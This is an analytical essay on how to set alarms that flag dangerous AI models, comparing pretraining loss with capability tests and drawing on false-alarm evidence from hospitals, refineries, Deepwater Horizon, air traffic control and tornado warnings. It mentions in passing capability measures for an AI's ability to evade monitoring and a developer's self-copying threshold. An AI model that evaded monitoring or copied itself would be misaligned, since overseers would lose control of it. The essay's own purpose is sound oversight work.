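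During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next fragment of a text. Its loss is the average of −log *p* over many fragments, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the fragment that came next. Perplexity is e<sup>loss</sup> if the logarithm is natural. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments. Lower loss and perplexity mean better predictions.

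OpenAI measures loss on internal code that it keeps out of training. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and had fallen to about 0.76 when models began solving open mathematical problems. If the loss is calculated with natural logarithms, those figures correspond to perplexities of about 2.7 and 2.1.

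Measuring a model's loss on private code avoids several of the problems with capability tests. The result depends much less on clever prompting, the code is unlikely to leak into training data, and a model can keep improving without reaching a perfect score. Developers can also use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, which gives them early notice. Loss is a better guide than computing power alone because it also reflects more efficient training.

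The main weakness of an alarm based on loss is that it doesn't account for anything that happens after pretraining. Kaplan made this objection in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's reply of 4 December. Reinforcement learning, the later stage, teaches a model to solve problems and write code by rewarding good answers. The table lists OpenAI models from Kaplan's figures with their scores on Anthropic's capability index. Suppose, for illustration, that a score of 140 is dangerous and that the alarm sounds when loss falls below 0.89.

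| Model | Loss | Capability index | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | Correct silence |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | Missed alarm |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | Missed alarm |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | False alarm |

The alarm is wrong about three of the four models, and no limit would make it right about all four, because GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss. A limit of 0.91, for example, would catch o1 and o3 but would also flag GPT-4o.

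These models come from a period when loss tracked progress especially poorly. Zvi Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had similar scores. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from training after pretraining. Loss began falling again with GPT-5.3, so it would track recent progress better. But an alarm based on loss alone would not have gone off during most of the development of models that reason step by step.

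In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated the size of this error for reasoning models with downloadable weights. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on a general capability index rose 52% as fast as they did at the frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same holds for the leading companies' models, a fixed limit on perplexity could slow progress by only about half, though Ivanov doubts this can be assumed. A limit that was safe when developers agreed on it would then gradually begin to miss dangerous models.

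A limit on loss could also make the error worse. Kaplan argues that developers who could not lower their loss further would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". The past relationship between loss and ability would then no longer hold. Developers could also change the measured loss by altering the training mix or the test format, without making a model less capable.

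A false alarm like the one about GPT-4.5 can still be useful to a developer that needs months to build safeguards. According to Mowshowitz, GPT-5.5 had a similar loss to GPT-4.5. A low loss can therefore be an early sign of what a model could do after better training, even if the current version falls short.

Perplexity, which is calculated from loss, makes more sense as an additional trigger than as a replacement for capability tests. If either could trigger an alarm, loss would help detect strong new base models and capability tests would catch gains from later training, but there would be more false alarms. Pachocki didn't propose relying on loss alone, and Kaplan also wants to combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research.

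Developers would still have to decide which loss should trigger the alarm, and no one knows in advance which abilities will appear at which loss. They also couldn't simply agree on one number, because each company measures loss on its own code. Kaplan says outsiders can compare the slopes of OpenAI's and Anthropic's curves but not the values. OpenAI's proposals don't name any outsider to check the measurements, whereas Kaplan suggests placing independent evaluators inside the companies.

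## What hospital alarms show about false alarms

Hospitals know much more about their alarms' errors than AI developers know about theirs, because hospital staff usually find out soon whether a patient was in danger. Bedside monitors, which track signs such as heart rhythm, breathing and blood oxygen, are the most studied example of alarms set for high sensitivity. Manufacturers purposely give them low specificity, according to *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit*. This causes a very large number of false alarms. It is harder to establish whether those false alarms also make staff miss real emergencies.

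### How many alarms are false

*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) recorded every monitor alarm in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco for a month. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 made a sound, which is 187 a day for each occupied bed, or about one every eight minutes.

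Four nurse researchers then checked 12,671 alarms for six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm. They judged 88.8% of them false, so the positive predictive value was about 11%. About a third of the alarms for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart stops pumping blood, were false, compared with 97% of those for ventricular bradycardia, an abnormally slow rhythm.

One patient set off 45% of the alarms that the nurses checked. But even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were false too.

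The researchers judged only alarms that the monitors had raised, so their study can't show how many emergencies the monitors missed. The fact that 88.8% of those alarms were false also doesn't prove that the cut-offs were wrong, because real emergencies are rare and even well-chosen cut-offs can produce mostly false alarms.

### True alarms that need no action

A monitor can also correctly detect something that doesn't matter. Drew and colleagues found 502 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that can be fatal. One patient, whose implanted device quickly corrected each episode, accounted for 334 of them. Of the other 168, only 12 lasted at least 30 seconds, the duration at which treatment guidelines recommend drugs. Roughly one in 300 of all ventricular tachycardia alarms, true and false, signalled an episode that needed treatment.

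All 12 of those episodes were life-threatening. They occurred in six patients, three of whom had do-not-resuscitate orders. Staff tried to resuscitate the other three, and one survived to leave hospital.

In *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues avoided the words "true" and "false" because other studies use them inconsistently. They called an alarm valid if it correctly described the patient's condition. They called a valid alarm actionable if it led, or should have led, staff to treat the patient or consult a colleague at the bedside. They applied these definitions to 2,445 alarms at a children's hospital in Philadelphia.

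| | Intensive care | General ward |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarms about a patient's condition** | 1,014 | 1,431 |
| **Valid** | 75.6% | 38.9% |
| **Actionable** | 12.9% | 1.0% |

In intensive care, 95% of the heart-rate alarms were valid but only 1% were actionable. A more accurate sensor would hardly have helped, because the monitors were already measuring heart rate correctly, but the limits that set off the alarms were poor signs of danger. On the ward, where most of the alarms were invalid, better measurement would have removed many more. An AI test could have either problem, since it might wrongly detect an ability or correctly detect one that adds little danger.

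### Do nurses respond more slowly?

Bonafide and colleagues filmed 36 nurses for 210 hours. When an alarm sounded and no clinician was in the room, they timed how long the nurse took to come in or look through a window or door. They compared this response time with the number of nonactionable alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours. The table gives the response times from their statistical model.

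| Nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours | Intensive care | General ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30–79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

Response times roughly tripled in intensive care and doubled on the ward. In the raw data, however, the median response on the ward was fastest after 80 or more alarms, at 8.3 minutes, compared with 9.8 minutes after fewer than 30. The increase came from the slowest responses. After 80 or more alarms, a quarter of responses took longer than 57 minutes, compared with 18 minutes after fewer than 30. The top group in intensive care contained only 27 alarms.

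The study was too small to adjust for nurses' workload or how ill the patients were, and a nurse might respond slowly just because another patient is sick. A slow response could also be reasonable. If a restless baby has set off 80 harmless alarms since lunch, the next one is probably harmless too. But if it signals a real emergency, the slow response would still delay care.

Workload does seem to matter. HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* describes a later study led by Bonafide, in which nurses with one patient responded in 3.5 minutes and nurses with more than one took 10.6. Response times also rose by 15% with every hour of a shift. But nurses responded to alarms for potentially lethal heart rhythms in 1.2 minutes, compared with 10.4 for other alarms, so they were still telling alarms apart.

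*Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 396,011 alarms from three Swedish emergency departments and found a similar pattern. Staff typically took 11 seconds to confirm a high-severity alarm and 132 seconds to confirm a low-severity one. An extra 100 alarms an hour would add less than a second to the high-severity time and about 21 seconds to the low-severity time. Confirming an alarm isn't the same as helping the patient, but staff largely maintained their response to the most serious alarms. This supports grading warnings by severity, provided the grades are accurate.

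Recent reviews treat alarm fatigue as a real danger but show that researchers have measured it loosely. Michels, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, examined 32 publications and found no agreed definition. The publications used 27 ways of measuring alarm fatigue, 16 of them questionnaires, which can show that nurses feel overwhelmed but not that they miss emergencies. The review didn't assess the quality of the studies.

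*Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* found no significant difference in fatigue between German nurses who worked more than eight days a month and those who worked fewer, though nurses who work more might be expected to report more fatigue if exposure to alarms wears them down. The survey had only 70 participants, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes that researchers generally accept that more alarms cause more fatigue but lack evidence on how strong the relationship is.

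### Deaths linked to alarms

In 2010 a patient at a prestigious American hospital died after a cardiac arrest. The monitor had given several low-heart-rate alarms beforehand, but nobody working on the unit that day remembered hearing them. Drew and colleagues report that federal investigators concluded alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

Three years later the Joint Commission (2013), which accredits many American hospitals, issued a national alert about alarm safety. It cited more than 560 alarm-related deaths over four years in a Food and Drug Administration database. *Joint Commission Issues Alert on Medical Device Alarm Safety* (Becker's ASC) reports 566 deaths, but over five and a half years, from January 2005 to June 2010. The commission's own database held 98 reports from January 2009 to June 2012. ECRI (2013), a patient-safety organisation, lists their outcomes as 80 deaths,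 13 permanent losses of function and five cases of extra care or a longer stay.

These reports show that people die when alarms fail to bring help, but not how often, because hospitals don't report every case. *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue* says the true number could be up to ten times higher. The databases also don't record how many patients survived because a sensitive alarm sounded, so they can't show whether a stricter setting would have saved lives overall.

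"Alarm-related" also covers more than false alarms. The Joint Commission's *Sentinel Event Alert 50* lists devices that sound alike, default settings that nobody changes and failures to respond among the causes. *What every intensivist should know about how to survive alarm fatigue* adds that one alarm can drown out another. The commission still named alarm fatigue as the most common contributing factor in the reports it received, according to Bonafide and colleagues. But people made that judgement after something had gone wrong, without comparing similar patients on quieter units.

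False alarms can also cause misses more directly. Becker's ASC notes that staff who hear too many alarms may turn them down or off. Patients are then less likely to get help than the monitor's sensitivity suggests. If a monitor detects 99% of emergencies but staff respond in time to only 80% of its alarms, patients get help in about 79% of emergencies. With a monitor that detects only 90%, patients would get help in about 86% if its alarms were credible enough for staff to respond in time to 95% of them. Nobody has measured these response rates well enough to say which case is closer to a typical hospital.

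### A sepsis alarm that erred both ways

Some hospital alarms predict trouble instead of detecting it. Epic, which sells medical-records software, offers a model that estimates every 15 minutes how likely a patient is to develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it before outsiders had adequately tested it.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) checked the model's scores for 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 (7%) of these stays. The model would have raised an alert in 6,971 stays (18%), including only 843 of the stays with sepsis, which gives a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12%.

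Hospitals could not have fixed this by moving the cut-off. The model scored a patient with sepsis higher than a patient without it only 63% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The centres of the two curves were about half a standard deviation apart, compared with two standard deviations in the earlier example. To catch 80% of sepsis cases, the model would have had to flag more than 60% of the patients without sepsis.

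Many of the correct alerts were also of little use. Only 183 were for patients who had not received timely antibiotics, so about one alert in 38 identified a patient staff seemed to have overlooked.

According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic objected that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, which would produce more false positives. Epic also cited another study that associated its system with a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. A low threshold could explain many false alarms, but it should also have reduced the misses, and the model missed two thirds of cases.

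The two sides also defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which are imprecise and don't reflect what matters to patients. Even in medicine, people can disagree about an alarm's error rate because they disagree about what it should detect.

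According to Epic's own figures, reported in CAP Today's *Using predictive analytics to gauge sepsis risk*, raising the alarm threshold from a predicted risk of 4% to 40% increased the positive predictive value from 16% to 50%. If the predicted risks are accurate, the cost-ratio rule implies that a hospital using the 4% threshold considers a missed case 24 times as bad as a false alarm, while one using the 40% threshold considers it 1.5 times as bad.

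In a later test, University of Michigan researchers gave the model only data from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, and its accuracy fell to about 53%, HealthITAnalytics reported. They suspected that some of the model's usual data reflected doctors' existing suspicions. An alarm that relies on such data can score well without giving staff any new information.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, the new model scored the patient with sepsis higher 82% to 92% of the time. With the cut-off set to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, up from 7% to 14%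 for the old model at the same sensitivity.

Staff would still have to handle or silence between 21 and 35 alerts to catch one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours. Suppressing repeat alerts for eight hours would greatly reduce the number of alerts but not make them more accurate.

The cut-off needed to catch 60% of cases also varied between health systems, from a score of 14 to 37. A hospital that copied another's setting could therefore get very different error rates from the same software. Wong and colleagues recommend that each hospital test the model on its own patients. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the original version, and 95 were using the new one.

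### Repairs that make alarms quieter

The alarms most worth fixing are those about something staff already know. One patient in Drew and colleagues' study had a constantly irregular heartbeat and an average heart rate of 130 to 135. The hospital's default limit was 130. The monitor gave 15,296 alarms for the irregular rhythm and 15,433 for the fast heart rate, an average of 211 an hour over six days. Raising this patient's limit to 150 and turning the rhythm alarm into a silent message would have prevented most of the noise.

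Raising the limit to 150 for everyone would be riskier, because a heart rate of 140 may be the first sign of trouble in another patient. Limits fitted to each patient avoid that problem, but someone has to set them. The San Francisco monitors had a setting for patients with pacemakers that prevents some false alarms, but it was on for only a third of those patients.

Another fix is to delay the alarm briefly. In a cardiac unit, Drew and colleagues counted 6,196 alarms for a change in the heart's electrical signal that can indicate poor blood supply. Doctors treat the change as meaningful only if it lasts at least a minute, and 91% of the alarms ended sooner. In a Kenyan newborn unit, 87% of 565,413 alarms lasted 30 seconds or less, according to *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds*.

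If a monitor waits before sounding an alarm, every true alarm is late by the length of the wait. A one-minute delay may be acceptable for a gradual change in blood supply, but not when a patient's heart has stopped. An alarm that ends quickly may also have been useful. *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* found that two thirds of low-priority oxygen alarms ended without anyone silencing them, but the monitor's records could not show whether a nurse had given the baby more oxygen or changed its position. If nurses ended many of those alarms this way, a delay would suppress some useful warnings.

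Combining signals can reduce false alarms without this trade-off because it improves the detector. A patient brushing his teeth can produce what looks like a lethal rhythm in six of the seven available heart traces while the seventh shows a normal heartbeat. Bedside screens in San Francisco displayed only two of the seven. The patient who set off 45% of the checked alarms had signals too weak in six traces for the software to count every heartbeat, but the seventh was strong enough to use. Drew and colleagues recommend that monitors use all seven traces.

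They proposed these repairs but did not test them. Hospitals that have tried repairs have had modest or uncertain results. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* reports that the share of alarms nurses handled effectively rose from 38.9% to 46.9% after they received a manual on managing alarms. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (Ferreira, Carrajola and Catalão, 2026) links programmes that combine several measures to fewer nonactionable alarms. But *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units* (Ong, Vidanes and colleagues, 2026) found that benefits varied and that combined programmes had not been shown to work better than single measures.

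Ong and colleagues also found little direct evidence on whether staff watched patients better afterwards or whether improvements lasted. This gap is serious because a fall in alarms doesn't show that a change was safe; switching off every monitor would also eliminate alarms. The important measure is missed emergencies, which are hard to study because emergencies are rare. In a month of monitoring in San Francisco, only six patients had ventricular tachycardia that lasted long enough to need treatment. A hospital of that size could not tell within a few months whether a setting that triggered fewer alarms had made misses slightly more common.

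### A better detector

Breast cancer screening provides better evidence on both kinds of error, because doctors can count the cancers that appear after a clear scan. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström et al., 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard or AI-supported screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read every scan. In AI-supported screening, AI sorted the scans for reading by one or two radiologists and helped them spot suspicious areas.

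| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Sensitivity** | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| **Specificity** | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| **Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women** | 1.55 | 1.76 |

AI helped radiologists find a larger share of cancers without more false alarms, and it reduced their workload. In the two-curve picture, the distance between the centres of the curves grew from about 2.8 to 3.0 standard deviations. Lowering the old method's cut-off to reach the same sensitivity would have raised false alarms from 15 to about 26 in every 1,000 healthy women.

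The benefit to patients is less certain than the gain in sensitivity. The difference in the number of cancers diagnosed between screenings could be due to chance, since the plausible range runs from 35% fewer with AI to 18% more. Sensitivity can also rise if screening finds extra slow-growing cancers that would never have caused harm. However, sensitivity rose for invasive cancers, not for those that had not spread into surrounding tissue, and the AI group had fewer large or aggressive cancers between screenings.

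## What industrial, aviation and weather alarms show

Nurses who have dealt with many unhelpful alarms tend to respond more slowly, but hospital studies haven't established how often this harms patients. Other evidence on whether false alarms lead people to miss real danger comes from industrial accidents, laboratory experiments, air traffic records and tornado deaths.

### The Milford Haven refinery

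On the morning of 24 July 1994, a lightning storm disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. Staff tried to keep part of the plant running, and about five hours later it exploded, injuring 26 people. Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, lists several causes in *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*. The control system showed a valve as open when it was shut. The control screens gave operators no overview of the process. Staff should have shut the unit down, and too many alarms made their response less effective.

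According to the regulator's full investigation report of 1997, liquid built up behind the shut valve, spilled into the system that burns off waste gas, and overfilled a drum there. The liquid then broke a corroded pipe, releasing about 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons. In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, the two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds, and missed the important ones among the rest. The refinery had given 87% of its alarms high priority, so the priority labels did little to help the operators choose among them.

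Most of these alarms were accurate, because much of the plant really was in trouble. Milford Haven is therefore evidence about alarm overload rather than false alarms. Even when every alarm is accurate, operators can miss an emergency if each alarm reports a different consequence of the same fault. Fewer alarms might not have saved the plant, since the operators' screen would still have shown the wrong valve position.

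The best-known limits on alarm rates come from *Alarm Systems* (Publication 191, current edition 2024), published by the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA), a British industry body. The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) compares EEMUA's recommendations with the rates that operators in several industries face.

| | Recommended | Oil and gas | Petrochemicals | Power |
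|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Average alarms per day** | 144 | 1,200 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| **Peak alarms in ten minutes** | 10 | 220 | 180 | 350 |
| **Average number of standing alarms** | 9 | 50 | 100 | 65 |

The recommended average is one alarm every ten minutes. The magazine Chemical Engineering gives 12 an hour as the most that an operator can manage over the long term, citing Publication 191, the American standard ISA-18.2 and the international standard IEC 62682. The professional body IChemE, drawing on ISA-18.2 and Publication 191, defines an "alarm flood" as starting when there are more than about ten alarms in ten minutes and ending when the rate falls below five in ten minutes. *Alarm management by numbers*, published by Emerson, which sells control systems, suggests that only about 5% of alarms should have high priority.

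Plants can meet these limits, but many don't. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (2005) surveyed 37 operator consoles at refineries and petrochemical plants. In normal operation, about a third averaged less than one alarm per ten minutes, and another quarter averaged one or two. The limits come largely from the experience of companies that helped write the standards, not from measurements of the alarm rate at which operators begin to miss emergencies.

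### The alarm on Deepwater Horizon

In April 2010, gas from an oil well exploded on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico and killed 11 people. Three months later, the rig's chief electronics technician, Michael Williams, told investigators that the crew had kept the general alarm "inhibited". Fox News' *Rig worker* quotes him as saying, "They did not want people woken up at 3 a.m. from false alarms." PBS's *Oil rig alarm system was disabled before explosion, technician says* reported that the system had been inhibited for a year. Transocean, the rig's owner, denied that this was a safety oversight and said that too many false alarms are also a risk.

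According to the US Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011), the crew of the Deepwater Horizon had inhibited certain detectors, so that gas would appear on the control panel without sounding an alarm. Someone always had to sound the general alarm by hand. gCaptain's *Critical Alarms*, a mariner's rebuttal of the news reports, maintains that inhibited alarms still sounded on the bridge and that the setting only stopped the automatic responses.

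Whichever description is right, several gas alarms did reach the bridge crew that night. The rig's procedures required them to sound the general alarm once two detectors had activated. They sounded it only after two explosions, according to the National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council's *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012). No one shut down the engines, which may have ignited the gas. The US Coast Guard found that the crew had no training on when to do so. It also suggested that a visit by company executives might have delayed the general alarm.

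False alarms had led the crew to mute some detectors, but there is little evidence that this caused the deaths. The lack of a planned response looks more important. The rig had 27 detectors for combustible gas, and 13 of them triggered automatic responses such as cutting off power to the affected area. The detectors at the engine air intakes did not, because stopping the engines could let the rig drift away from the well. A false alarm there could itself have caused an accident, so the designers had a good reason to want a person to confirm the danger first, but nobody confirmed it during the emergency.

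The National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council recommended giving the crew a limited time to respond to a warning that the well is out of control. If the crew inhibits the warning or doesn't deal with it within a suitable time, safety systems should operate automatically. Crew members should also need a senior officer's approval to inhibit any alarm, and the rig's senior staff should regularly review which alarms are off. Without such reviews, a temporary fix can become permanent. The rig's chief electrician had heard that one automatic shutdown system had been "in bypass for five years", and that the whole fleet ran that way.

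### Acting on alarms and trusting silence

Neither accident isolates the effect of false alarms, which is easier to do in a laboratory. Psychologists distinguish compliance, which means acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which means not taking precautions while it is silent. Joachim Meyer introduced the distinction in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001) and developed it further. His *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* analyses how people should respond to warnings if they use the information well.

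In that analysis, compliance should depend only on the positive predictive value (the share of alarms that are true), and reliance only on the negative predictive value (the share of silences that are correct). False alarms would then make people less willing to act on the next alarm but no more anxious when there isn't one. Missed alarms would make people more anxious when there is no alarm but no less willing to act on the next one.

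Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested this with 32 students in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006; published in *Human Factors* in 2007). The students used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while they watched a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. In each of 80 half-minute trials, they had to report a failure if the gauge left its safe range, which it did half the time. One group had no help, and the others had a spoken alert that was perfect, prone to false alarms or prone to misses. Each imperfect alert was wrong in 32 of the 80 trials, and the students knew which kind of error to expect.

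| | No alert | Perfect alert | Prone to false alarms | Prone to misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Failures the alert detected, out of 40** | – | 40 | 40 | 8 |
| **False alarms in 40 trials without a failure** | – | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| **Average time to report a failure** | 0.82 seconds | 0.42 seconds | 1.91 seconds | 0.88 seconds |
| **Average time to report one after a true alarm** | – | 0.41 seconds | 1.69 seconds | 0.37 seconds |
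| **Students' ability to tell failures from safe trials** | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |

The last row gives the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. Students with the alert prone to false alarms were slower and less accurate than students with no alert. Even when an alarm was true, they took more than four times as long to respond as students with the alert prone to misses, apparently because they checked the gauge first.

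False alarms also reduced reliance, which Meyer's analysis did not predict. Before any alarm had sounded, students with the alert prone to false alarms steered worse than those with the perfect alert, a sign that they were watching the gauge when they could have ignored it. But misses did not weaken students' response to the alarms that sounded. Dixon and colleagues suggest that a false alarm is more noticeable than a miss and may damage trust in the whole system.

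The students still reported 93% of real failures with the alert prone to false alarms and about 96% with the one prone to misses, counting both the failures it detected and those it missed. The difference was larger for unnecessary reports, which the students made in about 30% of safe trials with the alert prone to false alarms and 18% with the one prone to misses.

The alert prone to misses did so little harm because the students could also read the gauge themselves, which let them catch 95% of the failures the alert missed. They could not have caught these if the alert had been their only source of information. The experiment also had just eight people in each group, one of whom the researchers excluded, and real failures were far more common than emergencies are in most workplaces.

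A larger experiment confirmed part of the pattern with alerts that made both kinds of error. In *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance in an Aided Visual Scanning*, Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler had 60 students look for the digit 3 in blurred images, a task modelled on airport luggage screening. Before each image, a red or green signal indicated whether the digit was there. Changing the share of correct green signals from 75% to 95% had no significant effect on how much students followed the red ones. But when only 75% of the red signals were correct, students stopped using the green ones, even though 90% of those were correct.

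The students would have done better by obeying the signals, even the poorer ones. They learned after every image whether the signal had been right, so their loss of trust in the green signals can't be fully explained by false alarms being easier to notice than misses. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may fear misses more, and therefore stop trusting the absence of an alarm when they see any kind of error. They also cite an experiment by Gérard and Manzey in which a few misses reduced reliance sharply, while compliance fell only after a larger drop in the share of true alarms. Laboratory studies agree that false alarms can weaken trust, but not that they always weaken it more than misses do.

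### Why air traffic controllers kept responding

Some investigators had partly blamed mid-air collisions on air traffic controllers who no longer trusted their alerts. In *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (2009), Wickens, Rice and colleagues looked for such an effect in radar records around 495 alerts that warned controllers in the United States of two aircraft getting too close. Nearly half of the alerts were false, with the share ranging from 28% to 58% between control centres.

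Air traffic controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered. But Wickens and colleagues found no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true, or that these controllers responded more slowly. Controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded.

They could do this because they were already watching the aircraft on radar. The alert was a backup to their own judgement, and they could usually see whether it was right. Under those conditions, ignoring a false alert is good practice. The students in Dixon's experiment could check too, but only by turning their attention from a demanding task to read an awkward gauge.

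The controllers' records don't rule out a small effect, because 495 alerts across several centres give few chances to see a controller ignore a real conflict. They do show that even when about half of alarms are false, experts who can check the danger directly need not fail in an obvious way. Operators who can't check it directly may do worse. gCaptain quotes a *New York Times* report that dispatchers on the Washington subway had been ignoring 9,000 alarms a week.

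### Tornado warnings

People who receive a tornado warning usually can't check it until it is too late to shelter. About three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms, meaning no tornado follows in the warned area. Meteorologists call this share the false alarm ratio. It equals one minus the positive predictive value and differs from the false alarm rate in the earlier examples.

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Simmons and Sutter compared casualties from U.S. tornadoes between 1986 and 2004, controlling for other influences on the number of victims. Tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in the false alarm ratio raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and injuries by 14% to 32%, depending on how they measured the ratio.

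This is the strongest field evidence for a cry-wolf effect, because it concerns deaths rather than response times or opinions. It is still indirect, because Simmons and Sutter could not observe whether victims had heard a warning and ignored it. Areas with many false alarms may also differ from other areas in ways the analysis missed.

A forecaster who waits for better evidence issues fewer false alarms but also detects fewer tornadoes and gives people less time to shelter. Simmons and Sutter found that these opposing effects on casualties were about equal in size, so the weather service could not expect to save lives by moving its cut-off in either direction and would need better forecasts instead.

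Later studies disagree about whether false alarms change what people do. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues found that people in counties with a higher false alarm ratio were less likely to take protective action, though people's beliefs about how often warnings were false did not match their county's record. In *False Alarms and Missed Events* (2015), Ripberger, Silva and colleagues found that people who thought warnings were inaccurate trusted the weather service less, and this made them less likely to say they would act on a hypothetical warning. In their data, beliefs about accuracy depended partly on the errors people had experienced.

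Lim, Liu and Egnoto reached the opposite conclusion in *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), which drew on four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. A county's false alarm ratio did not predict whether people took protective action. Residents overestimated the accuracy of warnings, and those who believed false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to shelter. The surveys relied on people's own accounts of their behaviour, which may make it look better than it was.

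An experiment by LeClerc and Joslyn, *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), may help explain why the effect is hard to find. Participants received advice on whether to treat roads against ice. They followed it less often when it had produced many false alarms, but the effect was modest, and slightly reducing false alarms made no significant difference. Participants followed the advice more often and made better decisions when they were also given the probability of freezing. This supports the graded AI warnings described earlier, at least for recipients who can choose how to respond.

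### How much applies to AI thresholds

Overload should not be a problem for capability thresholds. The developer in the earlier example, who ran 24 tests a year, had two or three false alarms a year, fewer than a petrochemical operator typically receives in five minutes. But staff who review alerts from classifiers or usage monitoring could face alarm floods like those in a refinery, and the industrial limits are a reasonable starting point for them.

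The slower reactions in Dixon's experiment are also a poor guide to how a developer's executives will behave. His students had seconds to respond and another task to do, while executives have days or weeks and can order more tests. Taking an extra second to double-check would not matter to them, but a delay of several months might, if earlier false alarms led them to demand proof that takes that long to gather.

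Whether people can check an alarm for themselves probably matters more than how many alarms they receive. Company researchers who can read the test results and question the model are in a similar position to the air traffic controllers. Government officials and the public mostly have to judge an alarm by the developer's account of it. Outside evaluators with access to the tests could narrow that gap, making it easier to act on true alarms and dismiss false ones.

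Outsiders also lack the feedback that people in the other studies learned from. Students saw after each trial whether the alert had been right, and residents can usually find out whether a tornado came. After an AI alarm, safeguards may prevent the attack that would have shown outsiders the alarm was true. Suppose a developer raises ten alarms, six of them true, and two of the six dangerous models would each have led to an attack without safeguards. If the safeguards prevent both attacks, outsiders see ten alarms and no attacks, and may conclude that every alarm was false.

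The same lack of feedback can protect a developer that raises too many alarms, because nobody can prove that a particular alarm was false. OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 is a rare exception. In most cases, opinions about a developer's record will depend on what people already think of its motives, as the accusations of crying wolf against Anthropic suggest. The tornado surveys show that people can misjudge a record of alarms even when it is public.

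A stricter cut-off may therefore do little to improve a developer's credibility. Evidence that is still visible once safeguards are in place would probably help more. Besides committing to its triggers in advance and letting outsiders check the results, a developer could publish how many apparent misuse attempts its safeguards blocked. A blocked request doesn't prove that the model could have given dangerous help, but it is more informative than the absence of an attack.

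The lessons of the two accidents transfer more easily, since they concern how organisations treat alarms. A developer may rewrite a threshold it finds troublesome, much as a crew may mute a troublesome alarm. Either may have a good reason, as Anthropic believed it had when it turned its self-copying threshold into a checkpoint. The recommendations made after Deepwater Horizon would require that someone with enough authority approve each such change and that all of the changes be reviewed regularly. AI companies would also need approval from someone who doesn't benefit from having fewer alarms, because their executives, unlike a rig's officers, would not be among the most likely victims of a missed alarm.

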